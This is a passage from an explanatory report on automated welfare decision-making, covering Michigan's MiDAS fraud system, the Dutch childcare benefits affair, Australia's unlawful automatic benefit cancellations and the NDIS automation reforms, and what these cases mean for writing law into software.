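Michigan began planning MiDAS during a financial crisis. By 2010 the state owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment benefits. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, state auditors thought that staff were too reluctant to accuse people of fraud, and that this might have cost $158 million to $278 million in overpayments over three years. In its 2010 request for bids, the state set out to "reduce the costs of operations". An audit summary in Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data as other goals.

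The system cost about $47 million. Around the time it launched, the state cut more than 500 of the agency's staff. In the system's first quarter of operation, the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, up from $31 million in the quarter before. The state later had to refund nearly $21 million to people it had falsely accused.

The fund that received penalties and interest grew even faster, from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from it that year to help balance the state budget. Other factors explain part of the growth. A 2011 law toughened the penalties, and Carr notes that auditors had found that the agency collected no fraud penalties for more than three years, so the starting figure was unusually low.

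The documents clearly show that the state wanted to spend less on staff and to find and recover more overpayments. Both aims shaped the design. The request for bids, which CSG helped to draft, required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases when people had not replied. CSG also urged the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" of reluctance to find fraud, and suggested removing some of the innocent explanations from the questionnaire.

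CSG also advised the agency to tell people how much money was at stake and to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions, but the agency did not follow this advice.

The claim that Michigan built MiDAS to raise revenue from penalties rests on weaker evidence than the claim that it aimed to cut staff costs. Carr includes revenue among the system's purposes, but the passage relies on press reports. Neither the courts nor the news investigations identify a document showing that officials chose the fraud rules to fill the fund or the state budget. The revenue motive is an inference from what happened to the money afterwards. It is plausible, especially since it would help explain why nobody intervened sooner. But critics who fault the agency for inferring intent from circumstances should be equally careful when inferring the state's motives.

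### The lawsuits and the replacement system

Three lawsuits sought different remedies. One was *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case against agency officials, in which the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud determinations. Michigan later passed a law that prohibits fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his case. He sued in the state courts that September. Three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

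Bauserman wanted compensation for the harm as well as a refund. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors and refused damages under it. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency was liable.

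The parties then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people, a small fraction of those the agency wrongly accused, share the money. They receive an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions.

*Cahoo v. SAS* went less well for its plaintiffs. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their due process claim proceed against several officials, based on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without proper notice or a hearing. The evidence later showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court granted the last two officials immunity because they had not violated any clearly established law. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices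 were constitutional. Claims against CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built the software, were still pending.

The new rules did not immediately change how the agency worked. The agency said that trained staff had investigated every fraud case since August 2015. But in Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*, John Philo, a lawyer for accused claimants, described dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed the accusation could find no basis for it. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan reports that as late as March 2020, a person who chose "I needed the money" from the menu could be accused of fraud.

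MiDAS had not solved the original problem either. In 2019 Michigan had the highest rate of improper unemployment payments in the country, at 41%. The agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement, which the agency's director planned to introduce by 2025.

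## What if the law itself is harsh? The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia and Michigan, officials raised debts or made fraud findings without the facts the law required. The Dutch affair is a harder case for anyone who wants automated systems to follow the law. When the tax authority reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small errors, the country's highest court for benefit disputes agreed that the law required it to. Software that applied the law as the courts then read it would have produced the same demands.

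People often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal, but it combined three practices that need separate explanations.

| Practice | What officials did | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | Reclaimed a year's benefit over a small shortfall or a missing document | The courts upheld it for years and abandoned it in October 2019 |
| Group investigations | Investigated or stopped payments to many parents because they suspected a childcare agency or some members of a group | Suspicion of a group is not evidence about each parent in it |
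| Risk classification model | Used a score to choose applications for manual review | The privacy regulator found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory |

### How a €300 shortfall became a €9,000 debt

The childcare benefit began in 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the government's share at up to 96% for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. Parents pay the rest, which is called their own contribution. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the advance even if nobody has made a mistake.

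Requiring parents to pay part of the childcare bill has a sensible purpose. It gives them a reason not to buy care they don't need, and a childcare agency that secretly waives their contribution can inflate its invoices at public expense. But the tax authority treated parents who had paid slightly too little, or whose contract lacked a signature, as having no right to any benefit for that year, rather than just subtracting the unpaid costs.

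Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the government covers 90% of it. The mother receives €9,000 in advance and should add €1,000 of her own. She pays the childcare agency only €9,700, leaving her €300 short. If her benefit depends on what she actually paid, the calculation is:

benefit due = 90% × €9,700 = €8,730

repayment = €9,000 − €8,730 = €270

Under the all-or-nothing reading, the benefit due was zero:

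repayment = €9,000 − €0 = €9,000

She would have to repay more than thirty times as much for the same shortfall. If officials found a similar gap in three successive years, she would owe €27,000. The rule was also hardest on the poorest parents, because they had received the largest advances. A family with a 96% subsidy would owe €9,600 in this example, and one with a 33.3% subsidy would owe about €3,330.

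Some real debts were much larger. Van Nispen (2024), in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*, quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000.

The size of the debt could then lead to another penalty. According to Amnesty International, officials presumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if they had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. They did not check her intent, and the presumption barred her from repaying in instalments. A debt of €270 would have been well below the €3,000 threshold, but the all-or-nothing rule raised the debt far above it. The Dutch authority therefore inferred intent from an amount that its own reading of the law had inflated, much as Michigan had inferred it from silence.

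### Whether the statute required full repayment

The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) explains that the €9,000 debt depended on two separate readings of the law. Officials read the childcare statute to mean that even a small defect left a parent with no entitlement, and article 26 of the general act on income-related benefits to mean that they had to recover the whole resulting sum. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, approved this approach for years despite many warnings.

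The first reading had weak support in the text of the statute, which tied the benefit to childcare costs and required parents to be able to prove them. No provision expressly denied the entire benefit to a parent who had paid 97% of her costs. Officials and judges inferred that result from her failure to prove that she had paid everything.

Article 26 gave them more support, because it made a parent liable for the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". But a duty to repay an amount in full does not determine what the amount is. If officials had calculated the benefit proportionally, article 26 would have required the mother in the example to repay all of the €270.

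Dutch law also contained a general safeguard. The General Administrative Law Act requires public authorities to weigh the interests that a decision affects, and forbids harm to a person that is disproportionate to the decision's purpose. Defenders of the strict reading replied that the duty to weigh interests applies only where a more specific statute leaves room for it, and the Council of State held that article 26 left none.

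On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position on both points. It held that a parent who had paid part of her costs was entitled to a proportionate benefit, and that the tax authority could consider her circumstances and recover less than the full debt. The legislature had not rewritten the relevant provisions in the meantime, which is strong evidence that they had never required the earlier result.

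A critic could reply that judges stretched the text in 2019 because the affair had become a public embarrassment. That is a fair argument about article 26, whose wording favours full recovery, but it is much less convincing about entitlement, where the court dropped an inference that the statute had never stated. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and parliament added an express hardship clause in 2020.

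However, the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found that parliament had approved badly designed laws and then failed to repair them. A clearer statute would have specified how officials should handle a partial payment, so the harshness came from both the legislation and the way officials and judges read it.

The same inquiry describes a related mistake in other social security programmes, where a 2013 law allowed fines of "at most" 100% of the sum a person had wrongly received. The government's decree on fines made this maximum the normal penalty, with narrow exceptions. In one case, a woman whose husband had just died reported his death too late and had to return the excess benefit and pay a €4,500 fine. The General Administrative Law Act required officials to adjust a fine to the seriousness of the offence and the person's culpability, but the explanatory note to the decree asserted that this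 duty did not apply.

Herman Rottier, a judge on another of the highest administrative courts, told the inquiry that the statute prevails when a decree conflicts with it, but in practice agencies followed the decree. A programmer who started from the decree, the most detailed of these documents, would have encoded a 100% fine. The program could have passed every test based on the decree, and only someone who compared the decree with the statute would have found the mistake.

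### Suspicion of whole groups

The second practice began with suspicions of organized fraud. A special team at the tax authority investigated intermediaries, including childminding agencies, that might be helping parents make false claims. In the best-known case, in 2014, officials stopped payments to clients of an Eindhoven agency before establishing what each family had done. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh.

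If a childcare agency's invoices look false, officials may have good reason to examine its clients. But an invoice that the agency forged for one family doesn't show that another family lied about its childcare. When officials stop every client's payments before investigating, each parent has to disprove a suspicion that may have nothing to do with her. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which documents were missing often got no answer, so they could not tell what they had to prove.

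Officials also searched for applicants by nationality. In one investigation, they responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality by examining all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if everyone in the alert had committed fraud, they would have been at most about 2.5% of those examined. The tax authority ran these searches separately from the risk model, and its staff chose which group to examine.

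### How the risk classification model worked

The model was a scoring system, not a language model. Its developers compared past applications that officials had marked as correct with those marked as incorrect. The system scored each new application on several dozen characteristics, or risk factors, and could adjust their weights as it received more data. A higher score meant that the application more closely resembled those marked as incorrect.

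The model therefore predicted errors and could not directly distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. If officials had rejected an application because a signature was missing, training on that decision could lead the model to flag similar applicants, even though the family had used the childcare. A more accurate model would have been better at finding people to whom officials would apply the strict rule.

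One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. But parents did not need it to receive the benefit if they lived in the country legally and met the other conditions. In response to Amnesty International, the government argued that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this because an applicant's score depended on whether her nationality was Dutch.

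The Data Protection Authority, the Dutch privacy regulator, ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Removing nationality from the model would not have been enough to fix it. According to the benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a 2022 analysis found that another indicator, labelled "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

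The tax authority ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, on applications for both childcare benefit and rent benefit. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a particular family had scored high. New applicants received no money until the review ended. Amnesty describes a general suspension of payments, but the agency's study reports that existing recipients kept their old payments during the review.

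The officials, not the model, then decided whether to change the benefit. Having a person make the decision offered little protection, because the officials applied the same strict law to everyone they reviewed.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The benefits agency counted almost 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. A manager who took this as proof that the model found real errors would be counting every reduction as a success, whether or not the official was right to make it.

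The same study gives reason to doubt many of those decisions. If a parent did not send the documents the agency requested, the law required officials to send a reminder and allow more time to respond before stopping the benefit. The study examined 100 childcare applications that the model had selected and officials had stopped completely. In 88 of them the parent had not fully answered the request, but officials had sent a reminder in only six. Some of these parents may not have been entitled to the benefit. The others lost it because they had not fully answered a letter, and the agency would still have counted their cases as errors that the model had found.

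The researchers also tested whether officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them than after other checks. They compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 that officials had chosen because the benefit was high. Both sets had equal numbers of cases with each kind of outcome, such as a stopped or increased benefit, and both included a group of recognized victims of the affair.

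| What happened to the childcare applications | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Officials sent a reminder after an incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Officials marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The government later recognized the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

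The last row leaves out the victims the researchers had deliberately included. The two groups were almost identical on this measure, and officials sent reminders more often to parents the model had selected. The clearest difference in the other direction is that officials marked more of those parents for future checks. Across all 2,400 files in the study, including those for rent benefit, officials referred only six to a fraud team.

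This is good evidence that the harshness came mainly from the rules and habits that officials applied after selection. One obvious weakness of the study is that the agency's own staff examined the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study also compared people whom officials had already selected, and did not examine whether they should have been selected. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases with each outcome, so their samples can't show whether the model led to more reductions overall.

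Biased selection of whom to check does more harm when the recovery rule is harsh. Suppose there are 1,000 parents with Dutch citizenship and 1,000 without it, and 100 in each group have paid €300 too little. If officials check 10% of the citizens and 30% of the others, chosen at random within each group, they will find about 10 shortfalls in the first group and 30 in the second. The bias therefore produces about 20 extra debts, each of €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule or €270 under a proportionate one. The selection is discriminatory under either rule, but the all-or-nothing rule makes the resulting debts large enough that they can bankrupt people.

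The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the government had recognized as victims of the affair. Even if the model caused the harm to all 5,500, they would be less than a third of the 19,000 parents who had received compensation by mid-2021, so most victims must have come to the tax authority's attention in other ways. Amnesty International, whose report focuses on the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the affair.

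### Anti-fraud work that had to pay for itself

In 2013 the tax authority discovered an organized benefits fraud, known as the "Bulgarian fraud". The political response was fast and included a new anti-fraud law. A confidential draft evaluation, *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), records that money for additional checks became available on the basis of a business case.

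An early version, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen*, shows how closely the savings and the model were connected. The plan was to run the model every month from April 2013 and withhold the advance when it found an increased risk. Applicants could still prove their entitlement, for instance by bringing documents to a counter. The document describes the experts' estimates of how much the checks would save as cautious. The estimates left out the savings expected from people applying more carefully once they noticed the stricter supervision.

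Even when estimated cautiously, savings are not a good measure of lawful decisions. Amnesty International, citing the first parliamentary report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020), says the authority had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to take as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

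The all-or-nothing rule made that incentive far stronger. Recovering €9,000 from the mother with the €300 shortfall contributed over thirty times as much towards the target as recovering only the €270 she had been overpaid. Under a proportionate rule, many reviews would have cost more than they recovered.

The later parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion about social security as a whole. It found that years of budget cuts had damaged services and encouraged agencies to justify their work through business cases. According to the inquiry, the money from wrongly paid benefits became a reason to look for more fraud, "even when it was not there". Officials were already using the strict reading before 2013, and judges, who had no savings target, approved it, so these findings don't show that anyone invented it to meet one. But the target gave the tax authority a financial reason not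 to question the strict reading.

Senior people had several opportunities to act differently. Van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, said on behalf of the first inquiry that ministers and top officials could have made other choices and so prevented, reduced or repaired the disproportionate harm. A better metric, one that subtracted the money the authority later had to return, would have made the results look much worse, but only after the courts changed their position. Until October 2019, an honest audit would have counted the €9,000 as a lawful recovery.

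### Compensation and the call to stop profiling

The number of victims was still uncertain when Amnesty published its report in October 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents had come forward and about 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each, or at least €570 million in total. The government had also announced payments for some 70,000 children. More parents have come forward since, and the government was still assessing and compensating victims at the end of 2024.

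The payments could not undo much of the harm. Families had lost their homes, and some parents had become ill or divorced. Milton Moreira Moreno told the second inquiry that he went to work at 14 because his family would otherwise have had nothing to eat. Amnesty also objected that the fixed payment did not compensate people for discrimination.

The affair was one reason for creating a state commission against discrimination and racism. Its May 2026 report, *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), urged the government to stop existing uses of data-driven profiling and limit its spread. The commission argued that models learn from records of earlier selective checks, and that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than random selection. It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone. If the government continues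 to use profiles, the commission wants it to prove in advance that they don't discriminate, directly or indirectly.

*Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (NL Times, 2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. Amnesty International went further in June, calling for a permanent ban on risk profiling by government and for agencies to stop using it in the meantime (Van Trigt, 2026). On 10 June, Beckerman, a member of parliament, proposed a motion asking the government to carry out the commission's recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government planned to respond to the recommendations together with the commission's final report.

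The benefits agency disagrees with the commission about what is practical. In the 2024 *Resultaten* study, it maintained that it receives too many applications to review them all by hand and still needs a way to choose which ones to check. It was already testing a new model for rent benefit. Random checks would keep past suspicion from affecting who is selected, but officials would have to review more families who had done nothing wrong to find as many errors as a good model would.

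Neither method would have protected the mother in the example once officials opened her file. If the tax authority had chosen parents by lottery before October 2019, it would have spread the €9,000 debts more fairly across nationalities, but each debt would have been just as large.

### Proportionality as part of the specification

Supporters of rules as code and of legal alignment both have to explain what their systems would have done before October 2019. A program based on the prevailing reading of the law would have set the benefit to zero whenever a parent could not prove full payment. It might have been harsher than the officials, because it would never have missed an absent signature. A language model instructed to put binding court decisions first, which is normally right, would have reached the same result, as would a model that perfectly predicted the Council of State's rulings.

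Following the law could still have made a difference, because officials were breaking other rules even while the courts accepted all-or-nothing recovery. A system designed to follow the whole body of law should not have scored people by citizenship, stopped a benefit before sending the required reminder, or presumed intent from the size of a debt. These duties came from data protection, equality and administrative law, and someone who encoded only the benefit formula would have missed them.

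Such a system could have pointed out that the statute did not clearly require officials to take the whole benefit away from a parent who had paid 97% of her costs. It could also have found the general duty of proportionality and estimated how many families the strict reading would push into serious debt. It would have had no authority to overrule the highest court. Lawyers who received its warning could have asked the minister to change the law, or asked the court to reconsider in the next suitable case. Until then, officials would still have had to decide what to do about families whose debts were already due.

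Designers can build part of this warning into a specification without having software decide what is fair. Before launch, testers can run a benefit program on thousands of invented households, changing one fact at a time. In the Dutch case, reducing the mother's payments from €10,000 to €9,999 would have raised her debt from zero to €9,000. A test for such jumps would have found this one immediately. For each jump, the agency would then have to identify the provision that required it, the purpose it served and the official who could depart from it.

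A jump can be acceptable, since any income or age limit creates one and legislatures are entitled to set limits. Designers also can't fix every harsh rule by adding their own formula. Capping repayments at twice the shortfall would be simple to program, but it would create a new legal rule, and it could still be too harsh for a parent who had nothing. Proportionality depends partly on facts that a benefits database doesn't contain, such as whether a family will lose its home because of the debt. The specification therefore has to give parents a way to present those facts before recovery starts, and an official the time and legal power to reduce the debt.

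A general instruction to "be proportionate" would help less, because it doesn't specify how to weigh public money against a family's hardship. The judges on the Council of State knew the general duty of proportionality well, heard from the parents, and still upheld the strict reading for years. A model trained on the decisions they published before October 2019 would have learned to treat that reading as settled law.

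## Which legal judgements may be automated?

Dutch officials applied a harsh reading of a statute for years while its wording stayed the same. Legislatures sometimes soften harsh laws, often by giving officials a choice they did not have before. An agency then has to update its software and decide whether a program may make the new choice. Two Australian agencies did neither when parliament softened a penalty for unemployed people in 2022, and they kept applying the old law for more than two years.

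### From "must cancel" to "may cancel"

The penalty is part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018. Under the Framework, unemployed people have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, or risk losing their benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was part of a larger department until July 2022, is responsible for the policy. Services Australia pays the benefits and can reduce or cancel them. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason.

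After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds able to meet them enters the "Penalty Zone". The first time a person there fails a requirement without a reasonable excuse, she loses a week's benefit, and the second time she loses two weeks'. After the third, her benefit ends, and she has to reapply and go without payment for four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the computer system that runs this process as large and mostly automated. The system follows business rules that officials wrote, and is not a language model.

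Until April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act left officials no choice about the penalty. If a person had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse, section 42AF(2) provided that the official "must" reduce or cancel her payment. On 8 April 2022 that word became "may". For a third failure, the difference looks like this in simplified code:

```
before April 2022
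  if persistent failures and no reasonable excuse:
      cancel the payment

from April 2022
  if persistent failures and no reasonable excuse:
      ask an official whether to cancel the payment
```

The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. If she had no reasonable excuse for missing the appointment, the old law required an official to cancel her benefit. Under the new law, the official could decide that four weeks without income was too severe.

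The software kept following the old version of the law. As soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled her payment. An official therefore took part in each of these decisions, but considered only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, as the old law required, and not whether cancellation was appropriate.

The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. Another 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled under a different provision, section 42AM, after DEWR decided to pause cancellations.

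The agencies did have legal authority to use a computer. Section 6A of the same Act lets DEWR's secretary arrange for programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The cancellations were still unlawful, because the secretary could not have lawfully cancelled a payment without considering whether to do so.

### Why the system kept cancelling payments

In April 2021, a month before the bill entered parliament, DEWR sent Services Australia a draft and explained that replacing "must" with "may" would give more flexibility, but that DEWR did not want to change how the process worked. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work.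 The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

Inside DEWR, policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The lawyers later said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it gave no legal consideration to how the change would affect automatic cancellations.

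In 2021, Services Australia asked what the change from "must" to "may" meant for its software and accepted the answer that nothing would change. A current language model would easily find such a change and flag its possible effect on the software, but that would have helped only if the flag also delayed the cancellations.

Instructing a model to follow the statute's purpose might not have helped either. DEWR could point to a passage in the explanatory memorandum that anticipated no change in the process, but the same memorandum explained that officials could spare a person when a penalty was "not the appropriate response". The statute was clearer than either passage, since the word "may" gave officials a choice, which the software removed.

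Testing did not reveal the error because the agencies tested against the wrong document. DEWR checked that each new software release matched its business rules, which still described the old law. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but it assumed that the automatic step was lawful. The Ombudsman's guide for agencies recommends that testing begin with the legislation.

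Parliament's 2022 amending act also required DEWR's secretary to make a more general safeguard, a "digital protections framework" covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the framework but postponed it after the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023, so that it would fit with planned rules for the whole government. The government did not introduce those rules, and by August 2025 the secretary had still not made the framework. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR should have made the framework and revised it later if necessary.

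### From the first warning to compensation

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to request advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the first warning, and about 130 of those after the draft advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that DEWR should have acted well before July once it had the draft, and had instead passed the risk to job seekers. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November.

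First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of people using the main employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An official would have had most reason to consider the circumstances of these people.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payment for 651 of the 964, or about two-thirds. Reviewers assessed the cases years later, often from thin records, but their findings suggest that exercising the discretion lawfully would have changed most of the decisions.

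The 604 people who had received compensation by then got about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks of benefit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find old records to dispute a refusal and had to claim separately for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money. The same report mentions concerns that unlawful cancellations under section 42AM affected others, citing an article in *The Guardian* about an analysis that put the number at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman has not made a finding on that figure.

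In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), DEWR promised to make "human decision-makers" a key part of the process. They are to consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. DEWR planned to spend 2026 removing automated steps "where required by law" and fixing known faults. It also planned to compensate more people. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in new funding. Reductions and cancellations are to stay paused until DEWR can show that the process is lawful.

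### Automating discretion in the disability scheme

In 2026 another part of the Australian government obtained broad new powers to automate. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for disabled people, and its agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. On 19 August, Parliament passed an act to reform the scheme, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The act received royal assent the next day, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the disability organization PWDA.

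The new section 59B lets the agency's chief executive arrange for a program to take action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The last phrase covers provisions that apply when the chief executive "is satisfied" of something. Other sections narrow this power considerably, so software is not allowed to weigh up a disabled person's circumstances as an official would, even though section 59B alone seems to permit it.

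Before automating such a judgement, the chief executive must write a "standard operating procedure instrument", which the Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) compares to a decision tree. For each judgement, the instrument specifies circumstances in which the answer must always be the same, and those circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. A case that fits none of them goes to an official. For instance, a program might approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and matches the person's plan, and pass any other equipment claim to an official rather than refuse it.

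A builder therefore has to specify the legal provision, the facts that trigger an automatic answer, the data that will establish those facts and how a case reaches an official. This resembles rules as code, except that agency staff, rather than parliament, write the rule that determines how the discretion is exercised. The chief executive must publish the draft at least seven days before making it, a requirement that the government added in July (Australian Department of Health's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026)).

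The test of objectivity may become harder to apply as models improve. In 2018 a program could detect that a claim was late, but not that a letter described domestic violence. A current language model can do both, but the second finding still isn't objective, because the model may misread the letter and the letter may be disputed. The agency would need to ask whether careful officials would agree on the fact, as well as whether software can produce an answer.

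Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) made the fullest case against these powers while the bill was before parliament, in a University of Technology Sydney submission titled *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorized the automation of discretionary decisions. They wanted a general ban, with an exception for decisions clearly in the person's favour. They also pointed out that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The equipment example in the revised version is an approval.

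The proposed exception would solve much of the problem of fettered discretion. A program that always approves certain claims does not disadvantage the people whose claims it approves. Automatic refusals are riskier because the Act gives officials only limited scope to consider a new argument. The chief executive can replace a wrong automated decision, but can't delegate that power to staff and has no duty to consider every request. Existing rights of review continue, although some automated steps have never come with such a right.

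The minister can also extend automation beyond the four provisions listed in the Act, which are mostly about claims and payments, to any other provision of the scheme's legislation. If the new provision involves a judgement, the minister must be satisfied that automating it is appropriate. Parliament can veto the minister's additions but not the chief executive's operating procedures. The Senate made 63 amendments to the bill, according to abilityNEWS's *Parliament passed the NDIS changes. It hasn’t resolved what these are* (2026). None of those in the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

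These rules don't apply to unemployment benefits. If they had, DEWR could only have automated cancellation after April 2022 by publishing a procedure stating that an official who finds no reasonable excuse must always cancel. Any welfare lawyer would have seen that this restored the "must" that parliament had just removed from the provision. But an agency only writes such a procedure if it realizes that a judgement is involved, and DEWR believed that nothing had changed.

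The Act is also lenient towards an agency that makes this mistake. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that automated decisions are decisions they could validly make, but failing to do so does not make a decision invalid. The memorandum justifies this on the grounds that doubt about thousands of daily payments would cause disruption. A decision can still be invalid for other reasons, and the courts can still review it, so a cancellation that ignored the discretion could still be challenged.

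### A general bar on automating discretion

The NDIS Act covers one scheme, but the Royal Commission had wanted rules for the whole government. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear route to review, public explanations in plain language and business rules that independent experts could examine (recommendation 17.1). It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2).

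Publishing the business rules would probably have been the most useful of these for the Framework. A lawyer who compared them with the amended section 42AF(2) could have seen that a step was missing. An auditor could have found this too, if the audit had started from the statute.

Brennan and colleagues count 46 provisions in Australian statutes that, as of 2024, let a computer make decisions. Many have no safeguards. The government consulted on a common framework in late 2024 but had published no results by May 2026. In July it announced that it would regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The legislation that follows will determine what a builder has to specify.

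Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes its main elements as openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. A machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. According to the summary, agencies would also have to assess the risks beforehand and list their systems on a public register, and the Ombudsman could audit them. OPAX recorded the bill as having reached its second reading in the lower house. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

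Under such a ban, a builder would first have to sort the steps of a decision into those that apply a fixed rule and those that require a choice. That sorting is useful, and the ban would have made the automatic cancellation unlawful from the day the discretion began. But the ban has the same weakness as before, because it depends on somebody sorting the steps correctly. DEWR's policy staff would probably have classed cancellation as a fixed consequence of finding no excuse. A public register and an outside audit would have given other people a chance to correct them.

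A right of override would have done less by itself, and its effect depends on its terms. In Australia's aged care system, the assessors who met older people had to accept the funding result that a computer tool produced. Chaney says that the government let staff override "clearly incorrect" results only after a revolt in the Senate. That standard would not have helped the job seeker who attended in the afternoon, because the system had not miscalculated anything in her case. To help her, an official would have had to know that keeping her benefit was a lawful choice.

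### British rules on automated and assisted decisions

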